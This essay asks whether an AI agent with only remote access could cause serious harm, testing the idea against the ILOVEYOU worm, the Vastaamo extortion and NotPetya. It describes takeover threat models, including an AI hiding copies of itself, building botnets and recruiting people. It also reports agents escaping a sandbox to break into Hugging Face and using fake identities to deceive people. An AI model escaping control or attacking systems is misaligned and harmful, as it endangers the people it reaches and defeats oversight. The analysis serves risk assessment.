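# Whether an AI agent could cause serious harm through remote computer access alone, and what human attackers show

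## The question and the argument from human attackers

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal. It runs on servers in a data centre and has only remote access, which is the ability to act on computers, accounts and people through a network, without being physically present. People who study the risks of AI disagree about how much harm remote access alone would allow. Much of that disagreement is about human attackers, because criminals, spies and soldiers have been using the same channels for decades.

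The usual objection is that an AI can't do much without a body. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk in Zagreb, the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski argued that Stephen Hawking's brilliance would not get his cat into a carrier if the cat didn't want to go. An AI on a server would start out in the same position, he said, and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants". Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, makes a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. According to Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024), Mueller considers it a fallacy to assume that superior computing would give a machine unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions.

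The usual reply is that human attackers have stolen fortunes, stopped hospitals and cut off electricity using only an internet connection. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* applies the same idea to a superhuman AI with the wrong goals, which "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". Cegłowski's cat is also a strange choice of victim, because people, unlike cats, have bank accounts, open email attachments and can be bribed. Having to talk to people is therefore less of a handicap than the image suggests.

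### What a remote actor can reach

Someone with remote access can reach data and software, money, machines under computer control, and other people.

Data and software matter most, since the rest usually depends on them. An intruder on a computer can copy, alter, lock or delete what it holds. Intruders generally get in by using a vulnerability or a credential. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. A credential is a password, key or token that proves the right to use a system. A stolen credential is often better for intruders because it makes them look like employees.

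Money is mostly data too, and whoever controls an account can move the money in it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports that @Truth_Terminal, a language model with its own account on the social network X, asked its audience for funds to hire a server, and by September 2025 held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from donations. This is evidence that an AI can get money without stealing, but not that it can do damage with that money.

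An attacker can reach machines through industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as switches, pumps and turbines. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, adds self-driving cars, robots and laboratory equipment to the list. Unlike the other channels, this one limits an attacker to what the equipment can already do, and only works where somebody has connected the equipment to a network. For example, an attacker could make a pump run dry or run too fast, but couldn't move it out of the building.

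The remaining channel is people, whom a remote actor can pay, deceive, threaten or simply ask. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discuss this channel at length in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the book's online supplement. They compare an AI on its owner's servers to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They also give three examples involving AI. Language models planned a storytelling event and invited humans to it. Another model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a flattering model, the number of users who demanded it back surprised researchers at the company.

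The prison comparison is better than the parade, but it is weaker than it looks, because a crime boss enters prison with a reputation, lieutenants who already owe him something, and men outside who will hurt anyone who disobeys, all of which he built in person. The parade and the protests over GPT-4o err in the other direction, because neither model was trying to get people to act and nobody was harmed. In a more relevant case from 2026, an agent created fake identities and used them to try to trick real people into installing malicious code, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*.

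### Three levels of harm

"Harm" can mean anything from a defaced website to human extinction, and people on both sides of the debate switch between degrees of harm without noticing. Three levels are enough to distinguish their claims.

- **Serious harm**: deaths, lasting injury to many people, losses of $100 million or more, or the loss of an essential service such as electricity or hospital care. This is a working definition with no legal standing.
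- **Catastrophic harm**: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
- **Mass casualties**: deaths in the thousands or more, up to the survival of humanity.

The catastrophic threshold comes from SB 53, a California law on the developers of the most advanced AI models. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026. The threshold's figures match the statute's full text, which is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. But the statute is much narrower than the figures alone.

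The legislature defined a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting with no meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. A human hacker working without an AI model therefore falls outside the definition, however much damage he does. Using the law's thresholds for harm without its requirements about the model's conduct makes it possible to judge human and AI incidents by the same standard.

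The law includes intangible property, so wiped data and stolen cryptocurrency would plausibly qualify, though it is less clear that a factory's lost sales during a shutdown would. The damage also has to arise from a single incident, so a thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each would not reach the threshold, even though they would total $2 billion.

The number of victims was also negotiated. An earlier California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version of the bill that set it at 100 people, while the final law sets it at 50. Whether an incident falls just above or just below the threshold therefore means little. It matters more that either casualties or damage can meet the threshold. An attack that causes more than $1 billion in damage without injuring anyone is catastrophic by definition, but it is not evidence that remote attackers can kill.

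### The argument and where it can fail

With these terms the reply to Cegłowski becomes an argument that one can check.

1. Humans with remote access alone have caused harm at a given level.
2. An AI agent can have the same access.
3. An AI agent can have at least the skill of those humans.
4. Nothing else that those humans relied on is missing.

So an AI agent could cause harm at that level.

This argument is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to describe how an AI would cause the harm. If people have already caused serious harm through remote computer access alone, then such harm is possible, which answers the objection that the idea sounds like science fiction. But the argument depends on premises that could each be false.

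The claim about human history fails if the attackers had more than remote access. If a gang breaks into a bank's computers from abroad but its own members collect the money from cash machines, the case doesn't show what remote access alone can do. The case would count if the gang had hired strangers online to collect the cash, because acting on people through a network is a form of remote access. Public accounts don't always make clear which happened. The claim can also fail on the amount of harm, if an early estimate of the damage turns out to be too high or nobody can show that the attack caused a death.

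Access seems the easiest premise to grant, but an agent has only the tools its operator gives it, unless it finds others. Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" includes "all the interfaces available to a human working virtually", meaning text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control, and the internet, which let it give directions to humans, order materials and direct experiments. In practice, developers often test models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and many services require an identity document or a face on a video call to open an account. Sandboxes can fail. PBS reported that in July 2026 AI agents in a test environment without internet access found a way online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has disclosed three occasions on which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

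Those incidents are also evidence of skill, since the agents did break in. Whether that is enough skill depends on which human attackers the agents are compared with. Matching a student whose malicious code gets out of hand takes much less skill than matching a military unit that spends months inside a power company. An agent that is excellent at finding vulnerabilities might still be poor at staying hidden or knowing when to wait. The person who starts an attack also needn't have the skill themselves. In July 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that AI is widening the gap between skill and ability, and that people can now carry out attacks they could not have devised.

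The hardest premise to establish is that an AI agent would lack nothing else that human attackers rely on, because there is no complete list of those things. Some attackers had a government that paid them and refused to extradite them. Others had colleagues they trusted, someone who could turn stolen cryptocurrency into spendable money, or years in which nobody was looking for them. The crime boss in prison had his men outside. An AI agent may have none of these, and it also runs on hardware that somebody else can switch off. Mueller's objection applies to this premise, since Mueller could accept that a machine might be a superb hacker and still deny that this would give it control of institutions. An AI may also have advantages that no human attacker had, such as speed, but whether they would make up for what it lacks needs a separate argument.

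### Ability, motive and the size of the claim

The conclusion that an AI agent could cause serious harm is about ability. More careful writers treat whether an AI would ever attack anyone as a separate question. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists one premise that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, and another that it almost surely will want something that destroys humanity as a side effect. Amodei accepts something close to the premise about ability but rejects the view that hostile behaviour is inevitable, and he sees the "if it chose to" part, whether an AI would choose to do harm, as the key question.

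Some objections concern motive rather than ability. Cegłowski's talk describes a former roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who did nothing all day but play *World of Warcraft* and smoke. That is a fair point about motive, but it doesn't show what the roommate could have done with the same computer and a reason to cause harm. The motive also doesn't have to be the AI's own. A criminal may order the attack, or the harm may come from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or operator's intentions and they fail to stop it in time. The agent needs the same abilities in either case.

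People overextend the argument most on the level of harm. The human cases support a conclusion only up to the level of harm that attackers have caused. If remote attackers have caused $1 billion in damage, then an agent with the same access, skill and support could also cause $1 billion in damage. It doesn't follow that the agent could kill fifty people, let alone everyone. No publicly known attack through computers alone has killed thousands of people, so the argument fails at its first step for mass casualties. Anyone arguing that an agent could kill that many people has to add something that the human attackers did not have.

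### Four versions, from 2016 to 2025

The best-known versions of the argument all add something, and they differ in what it is.

A popular 2016 version of the argument concerns a single superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human's, that has no body. Lions would easily kill a lone human without tools, but this machine could do better among people because it would have human society and technology to work with. Hitler, who took over a continent largely through oratory, is the argument's lower bound for what a superhuman persuader could do. Its lower bound for a superhuman programmer with internet access is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who posted a design to a forum and ended up with a fortune in the billions.

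Neither example shows that someone can cause serious harm through remote access alone. Hitler spoke in halls and had a party with a private army, so he did not act remotely. Nakamoto worked only through a network, but hurt nobody. The same version of the argument also includes a scenario in which a virus infects every computer in the world, including those that target nuclear weapons, and humanity then has to bargain. No human attacker has done anything like this, and that step depends entirely on superhuman ability.

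The philosopher Toby Ord was more careful about which steps have a precedent. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), a passage from his book *The Precipice* published in Nautilus, describes a series of steps a single AI system could take. It gets onto the internet and hides thousands of backup copies on insecure computers. It takes over millions of unprotected machines to form a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one command. It steals money from the bank accounts on those machines, then recruits people through blackmail, propaganda or payments from the stolen money. At that point, Ord writes, it would be as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld and much harder to get rid of. He sees nothing mysterious in these steps, because criminals have "already done all of these things using just the Internet".

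Ord is right that botnets, theft and blackmail have human precedents. The backup copies are a partial exception, since criminals have spread copies of their software around the world but never of themselves. Ord rightly claims no precedent for the next step, in which the AI has to "escalate its power again", for example by improving its own intelligence, inventing new weapons or manipulating world leaders. The human precedents therefore extend only as far as a very strong criminal organisation, which is easily enough for serious harm and probably for catastrophic harm. The remaining steps depend on an AI that surpasses people. Ord noted in 2020 that no AI system of the time could do any of these things, but the events of 2026 showed that AI can now at least get online unaided and break into other people's computers.

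Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs could be dangerous without superhuman ability. His 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumes AI systems that can do only what a human working remotely can do, but with enough copies working together to rival the human population. He compares them to a huge and rapidly growing set of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation "just by using the Internet", and argues that anyone who would worry about those humans should worry about the AIs too. Karnofsky sets motive aside and considers only what would happen if the AIs did coordinate against humanity.

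The imagined planet is a good image for dispelling the idea that a body is essential. It isn't evidence in the way that a botnet is, because no such planet has ever existed, and a reader's sense that it would win is an intuition about numbers. Karnofsky's account of how the AIs would win also goes well beyond hacking. They make money by trading and recruit human allies, who rent property and servers for them. They may already be operating robots and military drones because humans put them in charge of those. Someone who doubts that remote access is enough could accept most of this and say that the decisive steps came when people gave the AIs control of the machines.

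Yudkowsky and Soares state the argument most compactly when they write that an AI that can use the internet directly "can do anything a remote human worker or hacker could do from their computer". This combines three premises, because doing anything a hacker could do takes the hacker's skill and whatever else the hacker had, as well as access. Their main argument is about superintelligence and doesn't really depend on the comparison with hackers. They compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against the chess program Stockfish, where one can be sure that the program will beat any human without knowing which moves it will play. But chess players start with equal pieces and follow the same rules, while an AI on somebody else's servers starts with whatever it can get. According to AI Frontiers, the story in the middle of their book suggests that a less capable AI, on the level of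 a "moderately genius human", would also win, because it could copy itself almost at once, think faster and work around the clock. This version is close to Karnofsky's argument from the number of AIs, but adds their speed.

Amodei has since combined the two additions by imagining millions of copies, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner. He calls the lack of a body "the best possible counterargument" and answers that such AIs could take over or build robots and cars, and that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. None of these writers spends long on the smallest version of the claim, in which a single agent is only about as good as a capable human attacker. That version can be tested most directly against the record of human attacks.

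## Two people acting alone: the ILOVEYOU worm and the Vastaamo extortion

An attack by a single person is the natural first test of the smallest version of the claim. A lone actor plans and carries out an attack without partners, although he may use tools that other people wrote. A criminal group divides up the work, and the member who breaks in may never handle the ransom money. Such a group needn't be large or professional. Lapsus$, which extorted companies in 2021 and 2022, had about seven members by one estimate, and at least two were teenagers. A state team works for a government, which chooses its targets.

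Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila, and Aleksanteri Kivimäki, a Finnish hacker, are two of the best-documented people to have done great harm more or less alone. De Guzman's worm cost organisations around the world a great deal of money but did little lasting harm to people. Kivimäki's crime did irreversible harm to thousands of people, though it cost far less money.

### ILOVEYOU, May 2000

De Guzman was poor and internet access was expensive. People paid for a password to dial in with, and he wanted to use other people's. Schneier on Security's *Interview with the Author of the 2000 Love Bug Virus* (2020) recounts that he didn't regard this as stealing, because the owner of a password could still use it. His college disagreed and rejected his proposal for a thesis on a password-stealing program.

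De Guzman wrote the program anyway. The journalist Geoff White found him in 2019 at a phone repair stall in Manila and told the story in the BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila*. De Guzman said that he first sent the program only to people in the Philippines whom he had met in chat rooms, because only local passwords were useful to him. In spring 2000 he added a feature that emailed a copy to everyone in the victim's address book. This made the program a worm, meaning that it copied itself from computer to computer, although each new victim still had to open the attachment. He named the attachment to look like a love letter because, he said, "many people want a boyfriend". The email was also much easier to trust because it came from someone the recipient knew.

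On 4 May he sent it to someone in Singapore and went out drinking with a friend. The worm moved west as offices opened, from Hong Kong to Europe and then the United States, overwriting files and stealing passwords. Within 24 hours it had reportedly infected 45 million machines. Britain's Parliament shut down its email for several hours, and other organisations disconnected parts of their networks to keep the worm out, so these defensive measures caused some of the disruption. Most of the damage was temporary, but NASA could not restore some files from backups.

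De Guzman needed only modest skill. He made the worm by reworking an older program of his, and the Melissa virus had used similar tactics a year earlier, infecting about a million machines. In February 2001 Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old in the Netherlands, made a similar worm in a few hours with a toolkit someone else had written. It reached at least hundreds of thousands of computers.

Weak security contributed much more to the worm's spread. Windows hid the part of the attachment's name that identified it as a program, and a single click was enough to run it. Microsoft's email software, Outlook, then let the program email all of the victim's contacts. A huge number of offices used the same software, so the same method worked on millions of machines.

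He was also lucky. According to WHYY's *‘ILOVEYOU’*, copycats with subject lines such as "Very Funny" appeared within days, but none spread widely. Another imitation, NewLove, was far more destructive to each computer it reached but caused little damage overall. Timing must explain some of this, because the copycats reached people who had just heard on the news that they shouldn't open strange attachments. Still, ILOVEYOU was unusually successful, and judging email worms from it alone would overstate their power.

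### How far to trust the billions

Infosecurity Magazine's *Meeting the Author of the #LoveBug* puts ILOVEYOU's damage and repair costs at between $5.5 billion and $8.7 billion, and estimates from the 2020s are around $10 billion. Nobody collected the bills from millions of computer owners, so these totals must come from multiplying an estimated number of infected machines by an assumed cost for each, mostly in repairs and lost working time.

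Both of those numbers are uncertain. The figure of 45 million machines comes from press reports, and infections are hard to count when each one produces many emails. The US Veterans Health Administration received 7 million ILOVEYOU emails and spent 240 hours of staff time dealing with the worm, which is six weeks' work for one person.

Figures from the US Army allow a rough check. The Army estimated that 2,258 infected workstations cost it $79,200, or about $35 each. If the worm infected 45 million machines, the magazine's range implies a cost of roughly $120 to $190 per machine. At the Army's rate, the total for those machines would be about $1.6 billion. The Army may have left out lost working time, and a business that permanently lost files would have suffered much more than $35 in damage. The true total could therefore be several times $1.6 billion, or lower than $1.6 billion if the infection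 count is too high.

Even at the Army's rate, fewer than 3 million infected machines would have cost $100 million, so ILOVEYOU almost certainly did serious harm. It likely also reached the catastrophic threshold of $1 billion, but that is much less certain. Reaching it would take about 28.5 million machines at the same rate, and hours spent cleaning up computers would have to count as property damage or loss.

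### Vastaamo, 2018 to 2020

Vastaamo was a private company with 25 psychotherapy centres in Finland. In November 2018 an intruder copied its patient database, which held the personal details and visit notes of about 33,000 people. Prosecutors said that Kivimäki had been searching the internet for servers with missing or easily guessed passwords, and that Vastaamo's was one of them. Their charges appear in Länsi-Uudenmaan käräjäoikeus' *Tuomio R23 3965* (2024), the judgment of the district court that first tried the case.

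Almost two years later, in September 2020, Vastaamo received an email demanding 40 bitcoin, then worth €366,000. The company didn't pay. The extortionist published 100 patients' records on 21 October and another 100 the next day. On 23 October he ran commands meant to release 100 more each day, but an error in them released the whole database at once.

The day after that, he wrote to the patients and demanded €200 or €500 from each to keep their records private, although he had already leaked them by accident. The Fijian broadcaster FBC News reported that about 20 people paid before the victims realised their records were out. Prosecutors counted 20 completed extortions of patients and 20,745 attempts, so he can't have made more than about €10,000 from them. He would have made more than €4 million if everybody had paid €200.

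How much skill this took is open to dispute. The prosecutors alleged that Kivimäki used servers in several countries, strong encryption and break-in software that was not publicly available. They had a reason to stress this, because careful planning made the offence more serious in law. But nobody needs elaborate tools to enter a database with a weak password or none, and Vastaamo had not encrypted the records inside. Most of the sophistication seems to have gone into hiding, which failed. Kivimäki was experienced, though. A Finnish court had convicted him in 2015, when he was 17, of more than 50,000 computer break-ins.

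If the prosecutors' account is right, luck mattered here too. A search for badly protected servers happened to find the therapy notes of 33,000 people, which are among the most damaging kinds of data to steal.

### The evidence of injury

The ransom demand in the Vastaamo case was less than half a million euros, and the financial losses were far below $100 million, even counting the company's bankruptcy in 2021. If the case counts as serious harm, it is because many people suffered lasting injury.

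The district court called the crimes "ruthless" and "very damaging", according to the American newspaper Journal-News. The appeal court found that they had caused exceptional harm to many especially vulnerable victims, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*. Many of the victims were children or people in treatment for severe trauma. More than 24,000 people reported receiving demands, and more than 22,600 turned to Victim Support Finland, a counselling organisation.

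None of these numbers is a medical measure, and a person can ask for help without having suffered a lasting injury. The charge of spreading private information covered great suffering or merely the danger of it, so the court could convict without establishing how badly each patient had suffered. But the lack of a proper count doesn't mean the harm was minor. If even a small fraction of the 33,000 victims suffered lasting psychological injury, the case would meet the working definition of serious harm. Whether it also passed the catastrophic threshold depends on whether psychological injury can count as "serious injury" under a law written with other incidents in mind.

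The harm from the Vastaamo leak is also permanent, whereas companies could repair most of the damage from ILOVEYOU by cleaning their computers and turning their email back on. Another company took over Vastaamo's staff and services within months, so the therapy continued, but nobody can make the published therapy notes private again. FBC News found the whole database still on the darknet, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software.

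### Neither man could steer the harm

De Guzman wanted passwords that would give him free internet access in Manila, but his worm caused a worldwide emergency. Infected computers fetched the password-stealing part of his program from web pages that an internet provider in the Philippines quickly took down. The worm kept spreading without it, and the code he had added to help it spread caused nearly all the damage. He had no way to stop it. He says that he never expected it to reach Europe or the United States. That claim is self-serving, but a global outbreak would not have helped him get free local access.

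Kivimäki had more control at the start, because he could choose when to make his demands and how many records to publish. He planned to release the records slowly so that the company and the patients would always have something left to lose, but one mistake ended that plan.

Losing control like this is a serious limit for a criminal who wants money, but it doesn't limit the harm much. De Guzman's mistake made the damage much larger than he wanted, and Kivimäki's exposed every patient at once. Someone who wanted to cause as much disruption as possible would have had less reason to mind, but would also have had trouble choosing the victims or repeating the result, as the failed copycats of ILOVEYOU suggest. The two cases are evidence that one person can cause serious harm, but rather weak evidence that they can do so reliably and on purpose.

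### How investigators found them

An informal group of investigators came close to identifying who wrote ILOVEYOU within hours of the outbreak. The American journalists' association IRE lists an MSNBC story of 8 May 2000 as the first to name de Guzman. The same day, police raided a flat in Manila to which they had traced the worm. According to *Memories of the Love Bug worm*, by the antivirus industry veteran Graham Cluley, they first arrested the boyfriend of de Guzman's sister. Prosecutors dropped the charges against de Guzman because the Philippines had no law against hacking.

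Kivimäki took much longer to catch. The police named him as a suspect in October 2022, two years after the extortion, and in February 2023 French officers arrested him near Paris, where he was living under a false name. The prosecutors' evidence included seized servers, an analysis of cryptocurrency payments and a fingerprint report. Although he committed the crime through a network, they also had records of his travel and lodging from a hotel, a car rental company and Airbnb.

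The district court sentenced Kivimäki in April 2024 to six years and three months in prison. The appeal court released him in September 2025 because he had already spent so long in custody, and in February 2026 it raised the sentence to six years and eleven months. That was one month below the maximum, because he had reached compensation agreements with some of the victims. On 13 July 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal, which made the conviction final, according to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026). By then the police were looking for him again to serve the rest of his sentence, and his lawyer believed he was abroad. Kivimäki still denies the crimes.

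In both cases, the attacker was identified too late to prevent the harm, after the worm had spread and after the records were public. Kivimäki's earlier conviction hadn't deterred him. He avoided prison in 2015 and changed his Twitter profile to "Untouchable hacker god", according to Krebs on Security (2023). These cases don't show whether the threat of arrest deters more cautious people.

These two cases also don't show that lone attackers always get caught, since people can only write about a lone attacker once someone has identified him. Mydoom, a worm from 2004, spread even faster than ILOVEYOU, and nobody has established who wrote it. The author may have been one person, perhaps working for a spam gang, or several people.

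### How alone they were, and what teams add

It is not certain that de Guzman acted alone. He belonged to an underground hacking group called Grammersoft, and for years people suspected a fellow student, Michael Buen, of helping him. The main evidence that he had no partner is his own statement to White two decades later, although by then he had little to gain from taking all the blame.

It is less clear whether Kivimäki acted alone. Prosecutors charged him with acting "alone or together with" people they had not identified. During the appeal, they also charged a man living in Estonia with aiding the attempted extortion of Vastaamo. According to the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset, prosecutors said the man had used the same set of servers, which Kivimäki allegedly ran. Kivimäki's lawyers argued that this should weigh heavily in his favour, but the appeal court convicted him anyway. If he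 had help, Vastaamo was the work of a very small group. That makes little difference to how much skill an attacker would need, since no part of the known crime required many people.

One person's skill was therefore enough to cause serious harm when the target was badly protected. An AI agent wouldn't have to be an outstanding hacker to match either man, but it would have to find an opening as good as theirs. An exact copy of ILOVEYOU would fail today because software makers have closed the gaps it used, but a database without a proper password is as easy to enter as it was in 2018.

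Neither case shows that a lone actor can kill people or cut off an essential service. Teams carried out most of the costliest attacks, and Russian military intelligence carried out the most expensive, NotPetya. A team can study a victim's network for months and prepare an attack on a particular country or company. De Guzman, working alone, sent his worm to one person in Singapore and learned from his mother what it had done.

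## NotPetya: the costliest remote attack

NotPetya began in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, and within hours it had stopped work at companies on several continents. The attackers reached all their victims through networks, with no reported need for physical access. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military for "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The broadcaster DW reported that the British government also held the Russian military responsible. NotPetya is therefore the obvious case for studying how much harm people have done through remote access alone, although its rank as the costliest attack is open to dispute.

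### From a tax program to the world

The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms in Ukraine used to report their taxes. They broke into the company that made it and hid their own code in the program's updates, so customers who installed the updates also installed the attackers' code. *Pirates without Borders*, by the US Federal Reserve economists Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), describes how the attack then spread abroad through multinational companies. Their Ukrainian subsidiaries used M.E.Doc and shared a computer network with the rest of the company.

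Inside a network the code spread as a worm and, unlike ILOVEYOU, didn't need anyone to open an attachment. It broke into computers partly with a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked in April 2017. A second tool collected administrators' credentials from the memory of infected computers. Microsoft had already fixed the vulnerability that the agency's tool exploited, but many companies had not installed the fix, and the worm could use passwords from one computer without it to enter many that had it.

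NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, like ordinary ransomware, which locks a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. But the code kept no record of the decryption keys, so its makers couldn't have unlocked the data for anyone who paid. They wanted to paralyse Ukrainian banks, firms and government offices.

The worm infected 10,000 machines at the American drug company Merck within 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Merck Cyberattack Damages Don't Fall Within Policy Exclusion for 'Hostile/Warlike Action'* (2023). It eventually infected more than 40,000 there. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018) puts the worldwide total at about 200,000.

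### What it cost

Large companies' disclosures to their shareholders and the press are the best evidence of NotPetya's cost. Crosignani and colleagues found eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia for which they could study the attack's effects.

| Company | Business | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | medicines and vaccines | $670 million |
| FedEx | parcel delivery | $400 million |
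| Maersk | shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelez | food | $180 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | consumer goods | $117 million |
| Nuance | transcription for hospitals | $92 million |
| Beiersdorf | skin care | $43 million |
| WPP | advertising | $15 million |

These costs total about $1.8 billion, which passes the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic harm if lost business counts as damage. Much of the total is lost business. Mondelez, for example, spent $84 million investigating the attack and restoring its networks, and lost sales made up the rest of its costs. Merck may have lost more than the table shows, because it claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, as SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim* reports. The insurers said that their policies excluded warlike acts, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023.

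The companies' customers suffered too. Crosignani and colleagues compared firms that bought from the eight victims with similar firms that didn't, and found that the customers' profitability fell after the attack. They estimate that customers lost a further $7.3 billion, four times as much as the victims. The losses were concentrated among customers with few other suppliers.

The usual figure for the whole attack is about $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that the magazine Wired reported in 2018, and the government doesn't seem to have published a breakdown. The economists' two figures come to $9.1 billion, which looks like confirmation but may be a coincidence, since it is unclear whether the White House counted customers' losses at all. The economists also left out Ukrainian firms, and the security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. (That share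 may describe infected machines better than money, because a security company can count infections but can't see its customers' accounts.)

Other estimates do little to settle how much NotPetya cost. In *Rewriting History*, Tom Johansmeyer (2026) collected five. Two were the ends of a $3 billion to $57 billion range from researchers at the RAND Corporation, and he set both aside as outliers. The other three were between $8 billion and $10 billion, but the $8 billion figure came from an off-the-cuff remark that Johansmeyer himself had made at a workshop. "More than $1.8 billion" is therefore a much safer claim than "$10 billion".

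NotPetya also disrupted medical care. Heritage Valley, a group with two hospitals in Pennsylvania, lost its most important computer systems, including those for surgery and cardiology, for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). The department called this a threat to public health but didn't allege that any patient had died.

### Ten days at Maersk

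Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum that to recover from the attack, staff had reinstalled 45,000 PCs, 4,000 servers and 2,500 applications in ten days, SecurityWeek reported. Meanwhile, the company kept about 80% of its usual volume moving by hand. At its terminals in New York and New Jersey, people used paper because the computers, phones and gates had stopped working.

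Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* gives a longer timetable, saying that rebuilding all of Maersk's technology took five weeks. Deloitte, which sent more than 130 people to help, counts over 60,000 infected PCs. Each account makes its source look good. The most likely way to reconcile them is that the essential systems were running again in ten days and the rest took another month. Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge* reports that Maersk expected no effect on its profits by the last quarter of the year.

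FedEx's European subsidiary recovered more slowly than Maersk and was still doing some of its work by hand six weeks after the attack. Maersk's ships, cranes and containers were undamaged, and the company could replace everything it had lost by copying software onto machines it already owned.

### Why people can't react in time

At Merck, the worm took five minutes to reach about half of the machines it eventually infected. Few administrators could have worked out what was happening in that time, let alone responded.

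Self-spreading code is so fast because it grows like an epidemic. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, worked out the mathematics for Code Red, a worm from 2001 that chose its targets at random. Let *a* be the fraction of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected. Let *K* be the number of new victims that each infected machine finds per unit of time at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean. Then the infected fraction grows at the rate

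da/dt = K · a · (1 − a)

The equation includes *a* because every infected machine attacks others, and (1 − *a*) because an attack adds to the total only if it hits an uninfected machine. Early on, *a* is tiny and (1 − *a*) is almost 1, so the number of infected machines doubles at regular intervals.

The number of machines infected by the Slammer worm, which appeared on 25 January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured this rate by recording the traffic that reached monitored blocks of internet addresses, including an unused block. Slammer exploited a vulnerability in Microsoft's database software that the company had fixed about six months earlier, and it infected at least 75,000 machines.

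Growing from one infected machine to 75,000 takes just over 16 doublings, or about 2 minutes and 20 seconds at 8.5 seconds each. The full equation gives slightly slower growth because fewer uninfected machines are left during the last doublings. It predicts that half of the machines are infected after 2 minutes and 20 seconds, and 90% are infected 27 seconds later. Slammer actually reached its full attack rate after about three minutes and infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten. It spread more slowly than the equation predicts because its copies sent so much traffic that they clogged the networks it spread through.

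Defenders would have had to act everywhere within about 80 seconds to stop Slammer when it had infected only 1% of its eventual victims. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which is quick by human standards. But Moore and colleagues (2003) point out in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that even the first of these sites acted long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could. The blocking relieved network congestion but did nothing to limit the spread.

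The same equation explains why a worm stops spreading. When 90% of the vulnerable machines are infected, nine out of ten attacks on such machines hit one that is already infected, so each copy finds new victims at only a tenth of the original rate. When *a*, the infected share, reaches 1, growth is zero. Slammer ran out of machines to infect without defenders having to stop it.

Fixing machines in advance therefore reduces the number that a worm can ever reach. It also lowers *K*, because a random guess is less likely to find a victim. Staniford and colleagues saw this in Code Red, which went quiet on 19 July 2001 and started again on 1 August. Each infected machine initially found about 1.8 others per hour in July, but only about 0.7 in August. The researchers inferred that administrators had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in between.

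NotPetya fits the equation only roughly, because it spread through company networks instead of guessing addresses across the whole internet. If Merck's 40,000 machines had all been equally easy to reach from one another, a worm that infected 10,000 of them in 90 seconds should have infected 20,000 well before two minutes. NotPetya seems to have taken up to five minutes, presumably because some parts of the network were harder to reach. The attack cost WPP only $15 million, partly because the company had never fully connected its systems.

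In this kind of attack, an AI agent wouldn't have much of the speed advantage that people expect it to have over a human attacker, because a worm spreads at machine speed whoever releases it. An agent could still be faster at the preparation, such as finding the vulnerability and breaking into the supplier.

### Small beside a hurricane

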